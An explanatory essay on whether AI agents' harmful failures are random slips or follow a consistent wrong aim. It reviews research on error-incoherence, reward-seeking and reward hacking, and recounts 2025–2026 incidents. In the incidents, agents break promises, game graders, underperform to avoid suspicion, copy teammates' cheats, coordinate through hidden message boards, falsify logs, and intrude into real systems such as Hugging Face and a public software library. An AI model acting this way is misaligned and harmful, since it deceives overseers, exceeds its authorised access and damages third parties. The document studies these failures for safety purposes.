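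Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants have spread widely despite their mistakes because a person reviews the output before it takes effect, which is very different from letting an agent act alone. If an agent makes a serious mistake on 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches nine in ten, mistakes get through on only 1% of tasks. Review works less well if people relax as the agent improves. If the agent's error rate then fell to 1% but the reviewer caught only half of its mistakes, they would get through on 0.5% of tasks. A tenfold drop in the agent's error rate would only halve the rate of mistakes that get through.

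More reliable agents also get more work. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the failure rate fell from 77% in March to 54% in October. Over a shorter period, agent work grew from less than the human total to about three times that total. These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined to count failures, but they suggest that failed work has grown even as the failure rate has dropped.

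Better reliability would make an agent with a harmful aim more dangerous. The agent would be more likely to complete a long plan, and the organisation using it would be inclined to check it less and give it more access. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's, and that companies might use good reliability scores to justify deploying agents too early.

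## Are harmful failures random or do they follow a consistent wrong aim?

Harmful failures can be random or follow a consistent wrong aim. A model that fails at a long or difficult task often fails differently on each run. But training can also teach a model to pursue whatever seems likely to earn a good score, and the model may then break the same rule almost every time doing so seems likely to raise its score.

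The difference matters because running an agent again, which helps against random failures, does nothing about a consistent wrong aim.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose two agents each do harm on 10% of their runs. Agent A always does harm on the same tenth of its tasks, perhaps the ones that involve money, and never on the others. Agent B has a 10% chance of doing harm each time it runs any task.

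Score a run as 1 if the agent does harm and 0 if it doesn't, so that the ideal score is always 0. If the agent does harm on a task with probability p, its average squared error on that task is also p, which splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The squared bias, p², measures how far the agent's average score is from the ideal. The variance, p(1 − p), measures how much its runs differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all tasks divided by the total error:

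error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Agent B's error of 0.1 on each task consists of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Agent A's runs on any one task never differ, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

If each agent ran every task three times and acted only on the majority result, agent B would do harm on about 2.8% of tasks instead of 10%. Agent A would still do harm on 10%. On the other hand, once testers found one of agent A's harmful tasks, they could reproduce the harm whenever they liked and work out what triggers it. (Error-incoherence looks only at errors, unlike the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, which would give agent A 1 and agent B a respectable 0.64.)

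High error-incoherence doesn't rule out a bad aim. A hypothetical agent C aims to sabotage its employer but does so in only one run in ten, chosen at random so that nobody spots a pattern. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, the same as agent B's.

### What *The Hot Mess of AI* measured

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They did the research in the summer of 2025, and more capable models than these have long been available.

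The models answered difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark and general knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. As agents, they fixed bugs in real software from SWE-bench. They also answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

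The researchers collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each. The commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of picking one, so their answers could reflect uncertainty. The main results split error into bias and variance using a measure that penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily, but squared error led to similar conclusions.

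On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which software tests each attempt passed. If a task has four tests and the agent's code always fails the last one, the error is all bias. If the code instead fails one of the four at random each time, every test has a 25% failure rate and the error-incoherence is 0.75.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

On every kind of task, models made less consistent errors as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

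Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. The researchers found the same difference when they split attempts at the same software task by number of actions.

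This comparison accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered answers. Uncertainty between answers might make a model both write more and answer less consistently. Some questions may also have wrong options that seem plausible only after a long argument, so a model could reach a wider range of wrong answers in longer attempts. With a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, whereas it should have risen if length itself were the main cause.

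Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make random errors, but they also give small consistent errors more chances to build up. If an agent veered slightly in the same direction at every step, then after ten times as many steps its average deviation would be ten times as large and its squared bias 100 times as large, while the variance from independent random slips would be only ten times as large. The finding that errors were more random on longer tasks therefore suggests that small consistent errors weren't building up in this way on the tasks in the study.

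### Do larger models fail more randomly?

The evidence on whether larger models make more consistent errors is mixed. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were equally or less consistent, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of their own to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

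f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The function is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at x = b. The matrix A made the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so a path to the bottom was hard to follow. The models learned from many examples of an optimiser's steps, then had to find the bottom using their own predictions. As the models got larger, squared bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

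However, the small models' bias came from a lack of ability. They lost the path and stalled some distance from the bottom, rather than competently pursuing a wrong target. Every example in their training led to the right target, so the experiment can't show how a model would behave after learning a wrong one.

The idea that smarter systems are less coherent comes from an earlier survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But people may call a large company incoherent because it pursues many goals at once, even if it achieves most of them.

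According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which is a fairer summary. They describe the link between longer reasoning and incoherence as their most robust finding.

### Averaging away the random part

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If an error consisted of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance, averaging nine independent answers would cut the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. Averaging more answers could not bring the total below the 0.01 of squared bias.

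An agent can average several estimates before it acts, but it can't average actions such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is often impractical for agents because an agent can't reset the world and try again, but they expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance too. If they're right, the tests and retries that help agents finish long tasks will also make the remaining failures more consistent, because random mistakes are the easiest to catch by retrying.

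### The dispute over the paper

Critics objected to how Hägele and colleagues originally used the word "incoherence". In ordinary language, an incoherent agent can't stick to a plan, but their paper measures only how much a model's errors vary between runs. By that measure, a model that completed 99% of its day-long tasks and failed the rest at random would be highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent. Hägele and colleagues accepted much of this criticism and now use the term "error-incoherence", which they distinguish from how often a model fails.

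A more serious objection is that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. Suppose a company moves its agents from short tasks to long ones. On the short tasks, squared bias and variance are each 0.04, so error-incoherence is 0.5. On the long tasks, squared bias is 0.05 and variance is 0.15, so error-incoherence is 0.75. A larger share of the error is now random, but the consistent error, measured by squared bias, has also increased.

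Hägele and colleagues reply that they wanted to study what kind of errors models make, separately from how many. That is reasonable, and on a fixed set of tasks both random and consistent errors should become rarer as models improve. But the harm from a consistent wrong aim depends on how often agents act on it, which error-incoherence doesn't measure.

These results are also hard to extend to models that hide their aims. Such a model would behave well while researchers measured it. Its only errors would be ordinary slips, so its error-incoherence might be very high. Hägele and colleagues note that they could only use tasks with clear targets, such as correct answers and passing tests, and that this limits what they can conclude about hidden goals.

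The revised blog post is more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest. It calls the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents. It also warns that models may still consistently pursue goals that developers trained into them by mistake. In the paper, Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + departure of that objective from what the designers intended

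They think the second part was negligible in their own tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that it would dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing. The next question is whether real training rewards the wrong thing, and what models learn when it does.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

After learning to predict text, most leading models go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the high-scoring ones. If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it.

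Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means reasoning about what would score highly and acting on it. In a well-known example of reward-hacking, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model, on the other hand, might decide not to cheat on a coding task because it expects the grader to notice, and would then behave well only as long as it thought someone was checking.

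Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed the preferences. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

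gap = R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to set these preferences against each other because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't have worked well either, because when the researchers showed GPT-5.5 such a conflict, it treated it as a test and wrote the code that users wanted.

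To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and then tried to identify which was which. This worked on most of the tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests, as the original model had.

They then studied four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests that later versions weren't simply better at absorbing the documents.

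A more worrying test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, although completing the task meant using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

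In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version broke its promise in most runs even though it had learned that the leadership valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the model was already dishonest before it learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

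### How general is reward-seeking?

These were unreleased versions of a 2025 model, without the safety training that OpenAI's released models receive. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and the promise test, but smaller and less certain on two other tests, one of which used realistic programming exercises.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a short course, on a different model, and Olmo 3's training may have given it less reason to think about graders. It doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning won't always produce reward-seeking.

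Newer models, however, show signs of a consistent wrong aim. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These several steps served one purpose, so a random slip is an unlikely explanation. In METR's tests before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its early submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

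Models that have learned to cheat also seem to favour graders more in general. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after other researchers trained it to reward-hack. Its average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on a neutral question of coding style. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

A model that wants good scores may not be very dangerous when grading is reliable, because it has every reason to do useful work and doesn't normally need to take over anything to score well. But a flawed grader favours convincing work over correct work, and the model might do almost anything when its work isn't graded. Højmark and colleagues also warn that an extreme reward-seeker might try to take control of the scoring process. A model could also seek good scores only to stop its developers from changing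 some other aim, and the method Højmark and colleagues use wouldn't distinguish this from wanting the scores for their own sake.

### Why would training favour a wrong aim?

A trait can spread during training even if the grader never looks at it. Suppose that a model sounds certain in half of its answers and hedges in the other half. The grader checks only whether the answer is right. By coincidence, 60% of the confident answers are right and 40% of the hedged ones are. If training strengthened each kind of answer in proportion to its success, the share of confident answers after one round would be

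(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The model would sound certain more often, although nobody rewarded confidence. Biologists describe the same process with the Price equation, in which the change in a trait depends on its covariance with success:

change in average trait = Cov(success, trait) / average success

Here the covariance is 0.05 and the average success rate is 0.5, which gives the same increase of 0.1. (The full equation has another term for changes that don't come from selection.)

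*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In a simple simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action, the researchers varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Training couldn't change how common the trait was if none of the available actions had it.

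A model could learn to exaggerate its success in this way, or because exaggeration fools the grader. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models in controlled tests learned to overclaim that their answers were correct, to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test, and to tamper with a score they could edit. In some cases these shortcuts became more common while normal performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only the scores would see nothing wrong. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once the models had learned them.

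Agents probably overclaim most when their work is hard to check. If an agent says that a program passes its tests, the user can run them, but if it says that it read 40 reports carefully and found no problems, the user would have to read the reports too.

Training on a variety of tasks may also favour working out what the grader rewards, because this can help with almost any task, while a trick that exploits one game is useless in the next. Suppose one model trains on 1,000 kinds of task and another trains on only one, with the same total number of attempts. Each specialised trick gets about a thousandth as much practice in the first model as in the second, but the first model can still practise reasoning about graders on every attempt.

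*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

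Varied training is an obvious remedy for brittleness, because a model that has practised on many kinds of task should depend less on the details of any one of them. But if the toy model's result holds for large models, the same training could make a model both more reliable and more inclined to seek reward, which would be awkward for developers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A wrong aim can also become consistent across a group of agents without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

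When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If agents cheated independently at the 7% rate, there would be a 69% chance that at least one agent in a team of 16 cheated, but less than a one in a million chance that a majority did. If the system accepted the first cheating attempt and the other 15 agents saw it, about 14 of them would copy it at the 94% rate. One agent's chance decision would then become the team's normal behaviour, and asking the agents to vote would make matters worse.

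Rejecting cheats was only partly effective. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat still went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that works. Both probably play a part. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such instruction. But agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which can hardly count as permission.

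Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the submissions were labelled. Three rounds after other agents could first see the planted cheat, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%.

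Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%), but the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The cheating therefore looks more like imitation within a particular situation than a lasting aim.

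Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. It could evidently recognise the fault, so inability probably doesn't explain its honesty. But Vaid cites another study in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The results may therefore not carry over to other models from the same developer or to other tasks.

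### Can an unreliable agent have a consistent aim?

Harmful failures can follow a consistent wrong aim even when an agent's reasoning is unreliable, because the aim is separate from the skill to achieve it. A reward-seeking agent that fails half of its tasks may still look for a way to cheat on all of them. Its failures might vary from run to run while the kind of rule it is willing to break stays the same. The agent doesn't need to remember a plan, since each new copy of the model starts with the same tendency.

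Whether bad behaviour looks random can also depend on the situation. If every run has the same chance p of breaking a rule, error-incoherence is 1 − p. The table applies this formula to the results from Højmark and colleagues and from Vaid. The figures are upper limits because some tasks may lead to more rule-breaking than others.

| Model and situation | Runs in which it broke the rule | Error-incoherence (at most) |
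|---|---|---|
| Late o3, believes the grader rewards honesty | 9% | 0.91 |
| Late o3, believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 87% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone | 7% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% | 0.06 |

A changed belief or one example from a teammate was enough to turn an occasional lapse into a routine one. Someone who tested either model only in the first of its two situations would have seen only occasional lapses and might have attributed them to chance.

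Mistaken beliefs can hide a consistent aim too. Højmark and colleagues note that models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. A reward-seeking model that guessed differently on each run would behave differently each time, even though its aim stayed the same. Better reasoning would make its guesses more accurate and its behaviour more consistent, but the model would still have the wrong aim.

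The most reassuring finding for the argument from brittleness is that errors become more scattered as tasks get longer. This makes an agent less likely to carry out a long, well-directed harmful plan by accident. Scattered errors offer much less protection against a wrong aim that training has rewarded thousands of times, especially when the agent can act on it in a few steps. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 also raise the possibility that an agent can do serious harm while pursuing its assigned task, because it misjudges what the task allows.

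## Can poor judgement make dangerous actions more likely?

Poor judgement can make dangerous actions more likely when an agent has the skill to carry out each step of a harmful plan but doesn't see that the plan is hopeless, unnecessary or forbidden. A better planner with the same aim wouldn't attempt it. Agents broke into real systems in 2026 after misjudgements like these. The incidents don't establish how often this happens. Developers can also learn from failed attempts that something is wrong.

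### Skill without judgement

Brad Taylor argues in *Misguided power-seeking* (November 2026) that an agent with strong technical skills and weak judgement may carry out the dangerous steps of a hopeless plan that a good planner would avoid. Suppose an agent could reach its goal by taking over some of its developer's computers, but has only a 1% chance of succeeding, and the developer will shut it down if it fails. A good planner would leave the computers alone, but an agent with worse judgement might put its chances at 60% and try. If it is also good at hacking, it may steal passwords and damage files before the plan fails.

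Let G be what the agent stands to gain from success, L what it stands to lose from failure, and e its own estimate of its chance of success. A purely calculating agent tries when

eG > (1 − e)L

If the gain and the loss are equal, the agent tries whenever e is above 50%. The true chance of success, p, doesn't appear in this condition, so p has no effect on whether it tries.

The earlier formula for expected harm assumed that the agent would make an attempt. Let a be the share of opportunities in which it does, S the severity of the harm if the plan works, and D the average damage from a plan that fails. With one attempt per opportunity,

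expected harm = a × (pS + (1 − p)D)

Brittle reasoning lowers p, the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds, but it can raise a, the rate of attempts, if it also makes agents misjudge their chances. Suppose agents have 10,000 opportunities to take a harmful action, each with a 1% chance of success. Good planners would try none of them. Agents that wrongly see one opportunity in 100 as promising would make 100 attempts. About one would succeed, and some of the 99 failures would also do damage.

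Poor judgement can also make an agent pass up a plan that would have worked. This matters less while workable plans are rare, because most of the agent's mistakes will then be to judge that an unworkable plan would work. An agent that picks the most promising of many plans is also likely to pick one it has overrated.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes easy from non-easy power-seeking, where power-seeking means trying to gain control over things like money or computers as a means to some other end. Power-seeking is easy if an AI has many routes to power that would almost certainly work. An AI with a bad aim would then have good reason to try, and how well it judged the odds would hardly matter. In the non-easy case, the AI might well fail, so a sensible one would weigh the odds against what it could get by behaving well. Today's agents are in the non-easy case for anything as ambitious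 as a takeover. Good security can deter a calculating agent by making success unlikely, but it won't deter one that misjudges its chances, so it then has to stop the attempt itself.

### Doomed attempts also give warning

The best reply is that an agent that attempts hopeless plans gives itself away. If someone notices one failed attempt in ten, the first warning in the example above would come after about ten failures on average. If the developer stopped every agent at its first warning, the chance that an attempt had already succeeded would be only about 9%. A good planner with the same bad aim would give no such warning, because it would wait for a plan that was likely to work. A poor planner might therefore do more damage at first but be safer in the long run.

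Early failures are useful warnings only if they are fairly harmless, someone notices them, and developers fix the cause. If developers only train a model not to repeat the attempts they caught, it may learn to choose plans that are harder to catch. Better judgement would then reduce the number of both accidents and warnings.

### Agents that pursue impossible goals

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) from the University of California, Riverside, Microsoft and NVIDIA tested agents' judgement directly by giving nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In a third of the tasks, a harmless-sounding request became harmful in context, such as a request to post the contents of a file that contained a threat. Another third left out important details, and the rest were contradictory or impossible.

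One impossible task was to set aside 20,000 gigabytes of a disk that held only 54. When the normal settings menu didn't allow this, agents tried more powerful commands, which sometimes damaged the disk's records so badly that the test machine would no longer start. A good planner would have seen that the task was impossible and stopped before touching the disk.

An AI judge read each agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the agent had set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it had fully carried it out. The judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time in a check of 48 runs. On average, agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. The table shows five of the nine models.

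| Model | Set out to do it | Fully carried it out | Share of intentions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |

The two small models did the least harm because they usually failed, so inability offered some protection. Claude Opus 4 showed the best judgement of the nine models but still carried out about twice as many undesirable actions as the small ones, because it was much better at completing the tasks it attempted. The completion score may also understate the damage, since an agent can wreck a disk without completing the impossible request.

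A prompt telling agents to pause and reflect before each step cut Claude Opus 4's rate of bad intentions from 63.3% to 21.1%. The model evidently had better judgement than it normally used. But reflection didn't always change what agents did. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the disk request was unsafe and unrealistic but went ahead because the user had asked for it.

Shayegani and colleagues found that AI agents intended to take potentially harmful actions 80% of the time, on tasks refined until they reliably produced this behaviour. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, misread this as showing that agents perform such actions 80% of the time. All nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Their research is better evidence of how agents behave when a request shouldn't go ahead than of how often agents receive such requests.

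### Replit's deleted database

The best-known case from 2025 fits this pattern. In July, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which had produced a good deal of working software within days. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, deleting records of more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that it couldn't undo the deletion, but he was able to restore the data.

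The command worked, but the agent misjudged first whether it could act without permission and then whether the damage was permanent. The failure served as a warning, and Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that customers rely on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the flaw can't be used this way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

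The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The agents were highly skilled technically. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. They divided up the work, shared tools and later signed messages cryptographically so that no agent could impersonate another. Some learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At Hugging Face, agents took production credentials and accessed private database records and code.

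Their judgement was much worse. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the codes they already had. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A leading agent also hoped that Hugging Face's computers might host the practice programs, though METR could not work out why it hoped this. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

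The agents also made poor decisions. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None replied in time, and it went ahead.

Poor judgement explains the agents' choice of a pointless target better than it explains their willingness to attack. According to METR, they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Better planners with the same attitude might have left Hugging Face alone, submitted the codes and cheated successfully.

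The incident also shows how a warning can fail. On 4 July, agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the earlier messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July. The next day, agents started another message board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Despite OpenAI's changes to the store, the new agents still had impossible tasks and were still willing to cheat.

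METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts. They examined the agents' behaviour, not the quality of OpenAI's response, so their account of what the agents did is more reliable than any conclusion about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The four Anthropic incidents, in which models had internet access despite being told they did not, happened in security exercises built by the same outside company. Each exercise had a fictional target, but none of the prompts listed which systems the model could attack. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

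In the earliest case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It correctly judged that the task had become impossible and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it searched elsewhere, found a password on an outside organisation's machine and took administrator control. It changed the machine's settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning never questioned whether it had permission. Part of the blame lies with the design of the test, because the model had no way to stop.

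Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged what it was allowed to do. After failing to break into its fictional target, it found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that it had none.

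Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript, with and without small changes. Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays. When the site displayed a notice prohibiting access, the rate fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information, so a clear notice might have prevented most of the damage.

In the third case, an internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked for it, reached the internet and ran careful tests to find out whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It broke into a neighbouring system, downloaded files and installed a program for controlling the machine remotely. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

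The model could interpret the evidence better than it did in the original run. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence to a fresh copy of the model, the copy judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model a working way to abandon a broken task without penalty. The model always used this option within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

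Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It planned to reach its target by publishing malicious software in a public library that programmers use, and it kept at this for well over 1,000 actions, trying different ways to register an account. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages, but one leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. The library removed the software within an hour.

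Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It also treated the security companies' scanners as actors in the exercise.

Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), before running these experiments. The later assessment says that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an unambiguous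 statement that the system was live stopped it from publishing the software by the original route in every replay, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of them.

The timing of the reminder also mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

These findings are hard to explain as a simple lack of reasoning ability. If Mythos 5 had misread the evidence at random, some of its mistakes would have made it stop, but nearly all of them favoured carrying on. According to the argument from brittleness, a misread detail eventually ends a harmful plan, but here the misreadings helped the plan continue.

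Developers may still be able to improve a model's judgement without making it less skilled. Anthropic had tried exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, but now considers that decision a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises later averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

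These incidents have mixed value as warnings. Nobody noticed the January case until August, after the other three had happened. Once Anthropic knew about the problem, it added impossible tasks to its pre-release tests, improved its monitoring and tightened its rules for outside partners.

### The UK government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had turned off some of the models' safeguards against misuse to measure their full abilities.

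Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the internet access was deliberate this time. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they couldn't do online.

In the most serious case, The Record reports, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on its own initiative. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how the model tried to manipulate a real programmer, who refused its malicious change. The model had found a plausible way to attack and approached the right sort of person, but it wrongly treated that person as a legitimate target and misjudged its chances of success. All the attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes.

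Of the incidents, this one best supports the view that doomed attempts are useful warnings. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, and later searched about 40,000 older transcripts for anything similar. However, the activity had gone on from 25 to 28 July, only days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, and that disclosure had not yet changed how AISI ran its tests. The attack also failed partly because a programmer decided not to accept the change, and a less careful one might have accepted it.

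### Why these incidents can't give a rate

The incidents prove that agents can do real harm despite poor judgement. They don't show how often this happens, because people hear about the agent that broke into a company but seldom about one that reached the same dead end and stopped.

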